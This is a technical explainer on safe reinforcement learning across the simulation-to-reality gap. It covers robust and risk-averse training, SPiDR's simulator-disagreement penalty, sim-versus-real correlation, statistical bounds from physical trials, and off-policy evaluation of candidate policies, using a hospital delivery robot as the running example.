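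Even with a perfect solver, training for the worst case might make a robot too cautious to be useful. If the hospital's set of possible environments includes one floor as slippery as ice, the robot has to drive everywhere as if it were on ice. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) criticizes worst-case analysis as overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent, and describes less conservative methods that concentrate on a chosen fraction of the possible environments.

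Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, approximate bad dynamics by disturbing the robot's actions during training, either at random or through an adversary that tries to raise the cost. They do this because a heavier robot or a slicker floor also changes the effect of an action. They prove that a policy that stays safe under every change to the training dynamics up to a given size will be safe in the real environment, provided the real dynamics differ by no more than that size. The real task must also have the same actions, an equal or higher cost limit, and states that map onto the training states without losing information about safety. The theorem does not establish that such a policy exists, and if one does, it may only stand still, which is safe in many environments. To discourage this, they give the policy a bonus for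 the distance the robot travels.

The researchers tested policies on three simulated obstacle courses under 64 combinations of mass and friction, with each set between 0.5 and 1.5 times its training value. On the simplest course, the worst total cost was 805 for a policy trained without disturbances and 3 for one trained with random noise at a weight of 0.29. The same noise reduced the worst cost from 863 to 96 on the second course but raised it from 537 to 859 on the hardest. These figures come from a single batch of policies, and the researchers warn against using them to rank noise levels. The results do show that adding noise in training does not guarantee a lower worst-case cost.

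Zubia and colleagues then used such a policy to guide a second policy as it learned a delivery-like task, reaching a goal, in the changed environment. The learner acted until it incurred a cost, and then the guide took over. When the robot was one and a half times as heavy and friction was halved, a guide trained with noise prevented nearly all excess cost from the start. But some policies that were robust on their own were poor guides, perhaps because a very cautious guide can keep a learner safe without helping it learn the task.

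### Weighting the bad cases more heavily

Risk measures fall between the average and the worst case because they take a weighted average that gives bad outcomes more weight. Queeney and Benosman's method, RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty), applies one at every step of training and needs only one simulator. After each step, it produces several altered versions of that step by stretching or shrinking the change in each part of the state. In their experiments the alteration was up to 20% either way, so a robot's 10 cm movement could become anything from 8 to 12 cm. The algorithm estimates the future cost from each altered state, sorts the estimates and averages them, giving the higher ones more weight.

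Suppose five altered versions of one step on the ward give expected future costs of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8. Their plain average is 4, and the worst case is 8. The experiments used a risk measure called the Wang transform, with its parameter set to 0.75. It gives the highest of the five costs a weight of about 0.46 and the lowest about 0.06, so the weighted average is about 5.5. A robot with a cost limit of 5 would pass on the plain average but fail on the other two measures.

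Queeney and Benosman prove that training this way is equivalent to preparing for the worst *distribution* over environments among reweighted versions of the one the designers chose, without having to search for it. The guarantee therefore depends on that choice. In their simulated tests, RAMU policies met the limit in 80% of cases, compared with 76% for domain randomization that varied the right parameter and 82% for training with an adversary that disturbed the robot's actions. Training with RAMU did not require knowing which property the tests would change. Much of the benefit came from the alterations themselves, since policies still met the limit in 74% of cases when a plain average replaced the risk measure.

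*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) uses a stricter method that prepares the policy for the worst environments instead of the worst distributions. It reports that the policy was safe in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, but earned slightly less reward. The policy still broke the limit in the other 13%.

### SPiDR: charging for disagreement

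SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, keeps ordinary domain randomization and its limit on average cost, but adds a **pessimism penalty** to the cost in situations where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. The policy can still enter these situations, but each visit brings it closer to the limit.

The method rests on a bound similar to the simulation lemma:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1−γ) × average of D

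D is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and the real next state, averaged over the simulators and the situations the policy encounters in them. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which the simulated outcomes must be shifted to match the real ones. If the simulated robot always moves 10 cm and the real one always moves 12 cm, the Wasserstein distance is 2 cm. The total variation distance would be 1, its maximum, because the two outcomes never coincide. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance.

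The proof starts from the same identity as the simulation lemma but bounds the one-step error differently. If a shift of one centimetre changes the future cost by at most L, then misplacing the robot by D centimetres changes it by at most L × D, and the bound follows. For the hospital, suppose L is 0.5 per centimetre and the average error is 0.02 cm per step. The real cost could then exceed the simulated cost by up to 99 × 0.5 × 0.02, or about 1.

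That extra cost of 1 is the same as a charge of 0.01 at every step, since the discounted number of steps is 100. A designer can therefore add the charge to the cost function and leave the rest of the training as it was. (The penalty that As and colleagues write down has a further factor of 1/(1−γ), which makes it larger than the bound requires and so errs towards caution.)

Suppose the delivery robot has a simulated cost of 3. With an average penalty of 0.01 per step, its penalized cost is 3 + 100 × 0.01 = 4, which is within the limit of 5. With an average penalty of 0.03, the penalized cost is 6, which exceeds the limit. Training must then find a policy that enters uncertain situations less often or has a lower simulated cost, so the robot must slow down or keep further away from people.

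D depends on the real environment, so simulated data alone is not enough to calculate it. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among simulators. The algorithm gives *n* randomly drawn simulators the same state and action, and each predicts the next state. It then computes the variance of the predictions for each component of the state, such as position or speed, and adds these variances to get *v*. The penalty is *v* multiplied by a constant λ.

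Say five simulators with different floors predict that the robot will move 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 cm in the next step. The variance is 2. With λ = 0.015, the penalty is 0.03, the level at which the robot failed. At half the speed, the simulators predict 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 cm. The variance is then 0.5 and the penalty is 0.0075. If every step had this lower penalty, the total would drop from 3 to 0.75.

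A slower robot spends more time steps close to people on this ward, which can raise its simulated cost. If that cost rises from 3 to 4.5, the penalized cost is 5.25 and the robot still fails. A robot that keeps its speed but stays farther from people, reducing its simulated cost to 1, would have a penalized cost of 4 and pass.

The full algorithm differs from domain randomization only in how it collects data:

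1. Draw a batch of simulators, and for each one draw *n* more to compare.
2. At every step, let the policy choose an action and run it in the main simulator.
3. Run the same action from the same state in the *n* comparison simulators and compute *v* from their predictions.
4. Record the cost plus λ*v* in place of the cost, and continue from the main simulator's next state.
5. Give the recorded runs to any CMDP solver and let it update the policy.

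In simulated tests on three tasks, eight or more comparison simulators were enough to keep the cost within the limit, and training took only slightly longer with up to 32. When As and colleagues mapped the disagreement between simulators for a cart that balances a pole, it was greatest when the pole was nearly upright and the action was strong, where a small difference in physics decides which way the pole falls.

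### What the safety theorem assumes

As and colleagues prove that a policy which solves the penalized problem also meets the cost limit in the real environment. Given the bound, the penalty is at least as large as the possible underestimate, so the penalized cost is at least as large as the real cost. Training keeps the penalized cost within the limit, so the real cost is within it too.

For this to hold, some policy must satisfy the penalized limit, the distance between simulated and real next states must be finite, and the expected future cost must not jump when the state changes slightly. A robot driving along the top of a staircase nearly violates the last condition. A few centimetres separate an ordinary delivery from a fall, so L would have to be very large there.

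The theorem assumes the ideal penalty, based on the true distance. A second theorem connects it to the disagreement that the algorithm actually measures. With high probability, the largest distance between any of the simulators and reality is at most

C₁*v* + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where the C's are constants (up to a logarithm of *n*) and ε limits how far reality, and each single simulator, may be from the average of all the simulators. This requires a bounded state space and at least a minimum of spread in the predictions. Drawing more simulators shrinks the last two terms but does nothing to C₂ε. A large enough λ can cover that term, but choosing such a λ means knowing how wrong the simulators are as a group, and simulated data contain no information about that.

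The Kullback–Leibler divergence, on which ε is based, is infinite if something can happen in reality that none of the simulators ever produces, so the assumption excludes such events. This may be reasonable for a well-studied robot in a laboratory, but it is a strong assumption for a hospital.

### The trials on real robots

As and colleagues tested the method on their remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Its cost was its kinetic energy while touching an obstacle, so harder collisions counted more, plus a penalty for leaving the arena. The Go1 had to follow walking commands and incurred a cost of 1 whenever any joint entered the outermost quarter of its range, where its legs might collide with each other. The researchers ran each car policy five times and each Go1 policy ten times.

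When trained with SPiDR, both robots stayed within the limits they had broken after ordinary domain randomization. The extra caution did little to reduce the reward, and on the car it increased it, because the policies without the penalty drove fast and often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost about the same amount of reward in the move from simulation to reality. As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm and found the same pattern.

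On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the others, while the SPiDR policies completed every trial without falling. This doesn't show that a risk measure is worse than a penalty, because RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings, and As and colleagues think the lack of domain randomization is the main reason it fell. They note that the two could be combined but did not try it.

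A simpler precaution is to train with a lower limit, as the hospital would if it trained its robot to a limit of 2 to stay under 5. On the real car, As and colleagues found that lowering the limit reduced the cost, but not by enough. At a limit of zero, the solver failed to find a policy that complied even in simulation. A lower limit is equivalent to a uniform penalty, so it restricts the car as much on an easy straight as in a fast turn near an obstacle, whereas the disagreement penalty is larger in the turn.

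Success depends on λ, and the way As and colleagues choose it qualifies the claim of safety without real-world data. They first estimate the typical size of *v* in simulation and choose a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost. On the real robot, they start with the largest value and reduce it until the real cost is close to the limit. If the first value is high enough, the first deployment is safe and later runs only improve performance. Choosing a high enough value depends on prior knowledge about the simulator. The policy never trains on real data, but this procedure uses real trials to set how cautious the policy is.

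The trials are also few, and the unsafe outcomes measured were a model car hitting obstacles and joints being near their limits. Neither robot had to avoid people. The results are good evidence that the penalty can close a gap that ordinary randomization leaves, but very little evidence about rare accidents.

### When all the simulators are wrong together

SPiDR's penalty measures how much the simulators differ from one another, but the hospital needs to know how much they differ from the ward. If the simulators share an error, they can all make the same false prediction. Suppose every simulated floor is level, but the real one has a raised metal strip at the lift door that makes the robot lurch. All the simulators predict that the robot will roll smoothly through, so their variance there and the penalty are both close to zero, and the policy learns to take the doorway at full speed.

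The penalty may still help with some missing effects. In one of the simulated race-car tests, the training simulators left out the forces between tyre and ground, and the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only method compared that met the limit. A plausible explanation is that the missing forces matter most during fast driving, which is also when differences in throttle spread the predictions most widely. Penalising the spread would then have discouraged fast driving. In the lift door example, the predictions do not spread more widely where the missing effect matters, so the penalty does not help in this way.

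The opposite error is also possible. If the simulators' predictions differ widely on how the robot slides in an empty corridor at night, the penalty will slow the robot down even though nobody could be hurt there. As and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

More draws from the same simulator will not reveal an error that all the draws share, but adding simulators built on other physics engines might. Muratore and colleagues report notable differences between engines even for rigid bodies, with friction and contact among the typical sources. But if every simulator omits a metal strip in the ward's doorway, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

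### Using knowledge of the real environment

Other recent methods assume that designers know, or can find out, something about the real environment. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, assume a known upper limit on the distance between the real dynamics and each simulator's. They use this limit to construct a pessimistic estimate of every policy's real reward, one that is never too high, and deploy the policy with the highest estimate. They prove that this policy's real reward falls short of the best possible by at most the estimate's largest error.

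The deployed policy's real reward is at least its estimated reward, which is at least the estimate for the best policy. That second estimate is below the best policy's real reward by at most the largest underestimate, so a tighter estimate always improves the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues suggest getting the distance from experts or from a small amount of real data. Without either, one can assume the maximum distance, which is always valid but makes the estimate overly conservative. Like Chen and colleagues' theorems, the result covers reward but not a separate cost limit.

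*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) describes a robot that starts cautiously and becomes less cautious as it learns about its environment. During training, one neural network learns to summarize an environment from a sample of the robot's experience in it, and another learns the whole distribution of future costs instead of only the average. After deployment, the policy's basic training is over, but the robot uses real experience to update the summary, and its behaviour changes accordingly.

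A number η between 0 and 1 sets how cautious the robot is. The robot judges its actions by the average of the highest 1 − η fraction of predicted costs, so η = 0 gives the ordinary average. If the costs 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 were equally likely, η = 0.6 would average only 4 and 8, giving 6. The robot starts with a high η and lowers it as its summary of the environment becomes more accurate. Han and Feng prove that without this caution, the real cost is at most the limit *d* plus a term proportional to the error in the summary. If caution lowers the cost by at least that term, the robot stays within the limit.

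The method was tested only in simulation, on a navigation task with a limit of 10 and a driving task with a limit of 20. The table gives the average cost and reward in test environments that differed from the training ones.

| Method | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time adjustment | 8.9 | 50 | 16.8 | 365 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 | 280 |
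| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Robust training with an adversary | 24.1 | 13 | 27.8 | 366 |

In Han and Feng's test, SPiDR slightly exceeded the cost limit on the navigation task, though As and colleagues had found it within the limit on a task of the same name. The two teams used different solvers and test conditions, and SPiDR's cost depends on the value of λ. Some SPiDR robots in Han and Feng's test stopped moving to avoid costs.

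The run-time method assumes that the real environment falls within the distribution of training environments and that the trained policy is safe in those. The designers have to work out beforehand, from extensive simulations, how cautious the robot should be at each level of experience, so an error shared by all the simulators affects that calculation too. The theorem guarantees a safe setting of η only after the robot has collected some minimum amount of real experience. Before that, the robot relies on a starting value from the same simulations.

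Han and Feng also assume that the real environment stays the same, and they leave sudden changes, such as from dry to icy pavement, to future work. A delivery robot that has spent the morning on a dry floor will have lowered its η by noon. If a cleaner then mops the corridor, the robot will be only as cautious as a dry floor requires until it has slid often enough to correct its summary.

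## Checking the simulator's safety verdicts against physical trials

Engineers have to run the policy on a physical machine and compare the results to find an error that all the simulators share, such as the missing metal strip at the lift door. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, where a simulator misses a failure that occurs in reality, from a false alarm, where it shows a failure that does not. A false alarm wastes some of the hospital engineers' time, but false confidence can lead to a patient being injured, so a single figure for overall agreement isn't enough.

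### Comparing scores across policies

The most common check takes several policies and scores each one in the simulator and in the real world. Let xᵢ be the average simulated score of policy *i* and yᵢ its average real score, and let x̄ and ȳ be the means over all the policies. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, define the **sim-versus-real correlation coefficient** as the ordinary Pearson correlation of these pairs:

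r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores equals 1 when the plotted points lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 when the scores have no linear relation.

Kadian and colleagues scanned a room with cardboard obstacles and loaded the scan into Habitat, a navigation simulator. They then ran nine policies on the same routes in the simulator and on a small wheeled robot. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours. With the simulator set up much as in a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the policies nearly always reached the goal in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. Much of the mismatch arose because the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped when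 it touched a wall.

The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the coefficient to 0.844. Since they chose it using the same nine policies, 0.844 is probably a little too high an estimate for other policies. But real robots stop at walls, so most of the improvement should carry over to those policies.

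Later comparisons, mostly of robot arms, suggest that a simulator has to copy the particular real set-up to predict performance on it. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between a general simulated benchmark and real robots, so policies that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse in reality. When the simulation mirrored the real experiments, the correlation was 0.895. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real attempts, and positive but less certain correlations for opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials.

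*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and that it doesn't directly test whether the simulator ranks them correctly. Some researchers therefore also use the mean maximum rank violation. *SimFoundry* (2026) defines this as the largest real difference in score between a policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, averaged over all policies. If three policies really succeed 90%, 80% and 40% of the time and the simulator swaps the top two, the violation is (10 + 10 + 0)/3, or about 7 points. If it swaps the bottom two, the violation is about 27 points.

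### What a high correlation leaves out

If four candidate policies for the delivery robot have simulated costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and real costs of 6, 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is exactly 1 and the rank violation is 0. Yet all four policies meet the limit of 5 in the simulator and exceed it on the ward. Adding the same amount to every real cost leaves the correlation unchanged, so the correlation cannot show whether the simulator gets the level of danger right. It can help the hospital choose the best of the four policies, but the hospital cannot use it to tell whether that policy is safe.

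Rare failures are even easier to miss. Suppose the four policies complete 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of their deliveries, both in the simulator and on the ward, but on the ward each knocks somebody over once in 10,000 runs. If the hospital tests each policy 100 times, the chance of seeing at least one such accident is about 4%. The hospital will most likely record no accidents and a correlation close to 1 between simulated and real completion rates. Correlating the accident counts instead doesn't help, because the formula divides zero by zero when the counts are all zero.

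Few comparisons between simulation and reality measure harm directly. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in testing automated driving. Of these, 132 made a direct or matched comparison, but only 34 of the 235 reported any safety outcome, and 26 reported collision rates. Studies much more often measured what the sensors detect and how the car moves.

### The hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum

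In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared safety verdicts from simulation and physical trials case by case, using a full-size self-driving car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They first drove around the site collecting laser scans and photographs, then used these to build a virtual copy, or "digital twin", of its roads, kerbs, buildings and signs.

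In the test scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. Three numbers define each case: how long the pedestrian waits before setting out (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so the recorded distance could still be about 2 metres in a collision.

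The researchers simulated 1,294 random cases, of which 2% were unsafe. They plotted the results and chose seven cases for the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three were safe but lay close to failures on the plot (M1 to M3), and two had only safe cases around them (S1 and S2). They left out another group of failures, with long waits before the pedestrian set out, because it was harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

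On the track, a motorized platform pulled a dummy across the road, and an operator started the platform by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs. The table lists the 23 runs that Fremont and colleagues reported.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Closest distances on the track (m) |
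|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 4 | 2 | 2.06 to 6.19 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 4 | 3 | 1.58 to 3.24 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 2 | 0 | 7.20 to 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 5 | 0 | 3.40 to 14.38 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 3 | 1 | 1.94 to 6.36 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 3 | 0 | 2.79 to 8.50 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 2 | 0 | 6.36 to 9.00 |

Of the 8 track runs of cases that had failed in simulation, 5 were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had been safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe on the track. The simulator was useful for choosing which cases to test, since only 2% of the simulated cases failed and eight track runs chosen at random would probably have found far fewer dangerous ones.

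The simulator was less reliable as a measure of safety. In M3 the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres away, but on the track it once came within 1.94 metres. Judged by distance alone, M3 looked safer than S1, and the only sign of danger was that failures lay near it on the plot. Repeated runs of the same case also differed widely, from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in M2. Each case therefore has some probability of going wrong on the track, which can't be captured by a single simulated pass or fail. For the same reason, the three safe runs of F1 and F2 don't prove that the simulator raised false alarms.

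When the researchers replayed the logs, they found that the car's software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second in the run that ended in the collision. In four of the other five unsafe runs, the software switched back and forth between yielding and going first. In the fifth, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

Fremont and colleagues also took four track runs with accurate position data, fed the measured timings back into the simulator and ran each simulation five times. They compared paths by their worst deviation, in metres or seconds. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by about 5 to 11, but from one another by only about 1 to 4. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

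The 93.3% figure comes from five of the roughly 1,270 safe cases. The researchers chose three of those five because they were close to failures, so typical safe cases might do better on the track. But the trials covered only one junction and one kind of pedestrian, so they provide very little evidence about cyclists, rain or a child running.

### What a clean record establishes

The five runs of S1 and S2 included no failures. To see what this proves, let *p* be the true probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

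(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is good once *n* reaches a few dozen. For five runs, the exact bound is 45%, so the GoMentum runs of the safest cases are compatible with a car that fails in almost half of such runs. The 15 runs of simulated-safe cases were not independent repeats of one experiment, but if they had been, a similar calculation that allows for the one failure would give an upper bound of about 28%.

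Sixty trials without a failure lower the bound to 5%, and 300 lower it to 1%. To show a risk below one in a million per delivery, a hospital needs three million deliveries without an accident. The fleet of ten robots with a one-in-a-billion chance of crushing a patient at each step would need three billion steps without an accident, which would take all ten nearly a year of continuous driving.

The calculation also requires trials that resemble actual use. Three hundred runs down an empty corridor at night give a 1% bound only for those conditions.

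### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Physical trials are expensive and simulated ones are cheap, so several groups have tried to combine them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference. They run many simulations, repeat a random few of them on the real robot, and use the pairs to correct the simulator's average:

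estimate = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Say the hospital simulates 10,000 trips and 2% of them are unsafe. It then stages 50 of the same trips on the ward, with staff playing the patients. Four are unsafe on the ward, but only one was unsafe in the simulator. The correction is (4 − 1)/50, or 6 percentage points, and adding it to the simulated 2% gives a corrected estimate of 8%.

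This works even if the simulator is inaccurate. On average, the first term gives the simulator's failure rate and the second gives the real rate minus the simulator's, so the simulator's error cancels. But the trips have to be a random sample of the conditions the robot will meet, and the engineers must be able to recreate each real trip in the simulator. Badithela and colleagues could satisfy this only approximately, because they had about 120 real objects for their robot arm to pick up and took the extra simulated objects from a separate library.

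A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise. With plenty of simulations, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between paired real and simulated results, so the method beats real trials alone only if those differences vary less than the real results do. In one experiment, the paired results had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method saved over 25% of the physical trials. It saved over 20% at a correlation of 0.59 and nothing at about −0.05. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to fine manipulation tasks.

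A saving of a quarter is worthwhile for measuring ordinary performance, but it doesn't help with accidents that the simulator omits. If the simulated result is always "no accident", the paired difference equals the real result, so fifty staged trips without an accident give the same upper bound on the accident rate, about 6%, as they would without any simulations.

### Betting on the next trial

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use simulators to decide how much weight each real trial should get. They start with a collection of simulators, each of which predicts the mean and the variance of the robot's score. Their algorithm then repeats four steps:

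1. Combine the simulators' predictions into one mean *m* and one variance *v*, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted well so far.
2. Bet that the next real score will be above the current estimate *τ* if *m* is higher than *τ*, or below it if *m* is lower. The stake is λ|m − τ|/v, up to a maximum of 1, where λ sets how boldly to bet.
3. Run the real trial, then increase or reduce an imaginary stock of wealth according to the result.
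4. Update *τ* to the average of all the real scores so far, each weighted by its stake.

Equal stakes would give the plain average. Mahboob and colleagues prove that unequal stakes give a smaller expected squared error exactly when they reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce. A tester can't measure either quantity directly, so the researchers suggest watching the wealth. If the bets have no real advantage, wealth that starts at 1 has at most a 5% chance of finishing at 20 or more. Growth is therefore evidence that the simulators are informative, but it doesn't give the probability that the estimate beats the plain average.

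Some of the simulators must help to predict the scores, though none has to match reality, and the real trials must be independent and run under unchanging conditions. In a physical test, a robot arm moved a bucket to a target 119 times, and the researchers measured how far from the target it landed. They used collections of artificial probability distributions in place of physics simulators. In runs of 30 trials, most of these collections gave better estimates than the plain average, particularly towards the end of a run, but a collection that the researchers had deliberately skewed to one side did not.

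The method estimates an average, which for safety could be the proportion of trials that fail. But if none of 30 real trials fails, every score is zero, and so is any weighted average of them. This estimate gives no upper bound on the risk, so the hospital would still need the 3/n calculation.

### Putting the simulator's failure rate to the test

The GoMentum simulations gave a failure rate of 2%, but this is not the car's risk at that junction, because the researchers drew the pedestrian's timings evenly from chosen ranges instead of from observed behaviour. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that tests of chosen scenarios need a link to actual use. They divide driving into types of scenario and add up the failure rates, each weighted by how often its type occurs:

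overall failure rate = Σ (failure rate in type *i*) × (share of type *i* in real use)

Without these shares, a long list of passed scenarios does not translate into a level of risk.

Zhao and colleagues also show that testing chosen scenarios is not always better at finding faults than testing at random from normal use. Suppose a hospital delivery robot's only fault shows up in 1% of its trips through lift doors. If the hospital divides 1,000 tests equally among ten types of situation, 100 tests involve lift doors, and the chance of finding the fault is 63%. With 1,000 random tests, the chance is about 10% if lift doors make up 1% of normal use, and over 99% if they make up half.

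Zhao and colleagues propose a criterion, risk estimation fidelity, for deciding whether a simulator is good enough. The simulated and real estimates of the failure rate must differ by less than a tolerance ε, with a confidence of at least 1 − α. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With ε set at 2 percentage points, the confidence is only 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the number of simulations raises it to 91%. The simulator passes only after its makers improve it and it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs.

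Running the improved simulator 50,000 times gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.0% for the simulator's failure rate. But based on the 500 road scenarios alone, the real failure rate could be anywhere between about 1.8% and 5%.

The criterion is also unreliable where safety matters most. Zhao and colleagues warn that it can certify an inaccurate simulator when a small sample contains no failures. If 50 real trials and 2,000 simulated ones all pass, the two estimates agree at zero, although the real failure rate could still be 6%. The estimates can also agree when the simulated and real failures are entirely different. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a failed check as good evidence of a problem with the simulator or the sample, but trusting a simulator that passes requires further evidence, such as the quality of its physical models.

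All these methods rely on correct records of the physical trials. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies logs that show a car's safety monitor made a mistake but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a hazard. It shows that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them conservatively. The hospital should therefore log needless stops and missed people separately.

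When the robot stops and nobody gets hurt, it is not always easy to tell whether the stop prevented an accident or was unnecessary. To find out, the engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the stop. They usually do this in a simulator, whose errors can then also enter the record of the physical trials.

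## Testing a new policy before it is allowed to act

Physical trials also have a drawback, because they require letting an untested policy control the machine. Staff can play the patients in a staged trial, but this covers only a few of the situations that arise on a working ward. Trying the policy on real patients would cover more situations, but it would expose the patients to the risk the trial is meant to assess.

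Suppose the hospital already has a controller that it accepts as safe, the **baseline policy**. Its engineers have trained a faster replacement in simulation, the **candidate policy**. Even a sound training method can produce an unsafe candidate. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which studies learning from fixed datasets, reports five training runs on one task. Three produced policies with costs between 4.7 and 7.3, but the other two policies had costs of 27.6 and 59.1. A certificate computed from the dataset did not flag the failure, and the paper concludes that only running a policy can expose such a failure.

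Tangri and Calliess try to do without that run. Their method, Dejavu, estimates the candidate's real cost from records of what the baseline did. It develops an approach that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, used to test policies before deployment. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline, and then freeze it.
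2. Run the baseline in the real environment and log every state, action and cost.
3. Reweight the logged costs by how likely the candidate was to take the same actions.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's real cost.
5. Deploy the candidate if the bound is within the limit. If not, log more runs and repeat from step 3, up to a maximum number of runs, and then refuse it.

A candidate that passes becomes the new baseline, and the engineers can train another.

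### Reweighting the baseline's record

The method requires policies that choose partly at random, with known probabilities. Suppose that at a blind corner the baseline slows down with probability 0.8 and keeps its speed with probability 0.2, while the candidate's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. In the logs, slowing down led to an average cost of 1 and keeping speed to one of 10, so the baseline's average cost is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8.

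To estimate the candidate's average cost, the engineers multiply each logged cost by an **importance weight**, which is the candidate's probability of taking the logged action divided by the baseline's. The weight is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 where the robot slowed down and 0.4/0.2 = 2 where it did not. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 × 10 = 4.6, which is the average cost the candidate would incur.

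Over a longer run, the weight at step t is the product of the ratios so far:

ρ₀:ₜ = [π̃(a₀|s₀)/π(a₀|s₀)] × … × [π̃(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ)]

where π is the baseline, π̃ the candidate, and s and a the logged states and actions. The candidate's expected cost is then the baseline's average of ρ₀:₀c₀ + γρ₀:₁c₁ + γ²ρ₀:₂c₂ + …

This needs no model of the ward. The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the ward's responses to those actions. The response probabilities are the same whichever policy chose the actions, so dividing the candidate's probability of the run by the baseline's cancels them.

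A weight that is the product of many ratios can become enormous. If every ratio is 1.01, the weight is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) shows that the variance of such weights can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Dejavu multiplies each cost only by the ratios up to that step, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this does not always reduce the variance.

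Tangri and Calliess therefore **clip** the running product, replacing any weight above a chosen maximum with that maximum. With a maximum of 2, a run's weighted cost on the ward can't exceed 2 × 100 = 200, and the confidence bound relies on such a limit.

Clipping can only lower the estimated cost, which can make a policy look safer than it is. The safety theorem assumes that no weight ever reaches the clip. Engineers can check this assumption because unclipped weights average exactly 1 at every step. The average after clipping is called the **retained mass**, and the estimate is too low by at most the discounted sum of its shortfalls from 1. If the hospital's retained mass were 0.98 at every step, the estimate could be too low by as much as 100 × 0.02 = 2.

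Clipping each ratio separately would be worse, because the engineers would have to clip every ratio at about 1.01 or less to keep the total bounded over long runs with γ = 0.99. With a clip of 1, the expected estimate could never exceed the baseline's cost, however dangerous the candidate was.

### A bound that engineers can check every day

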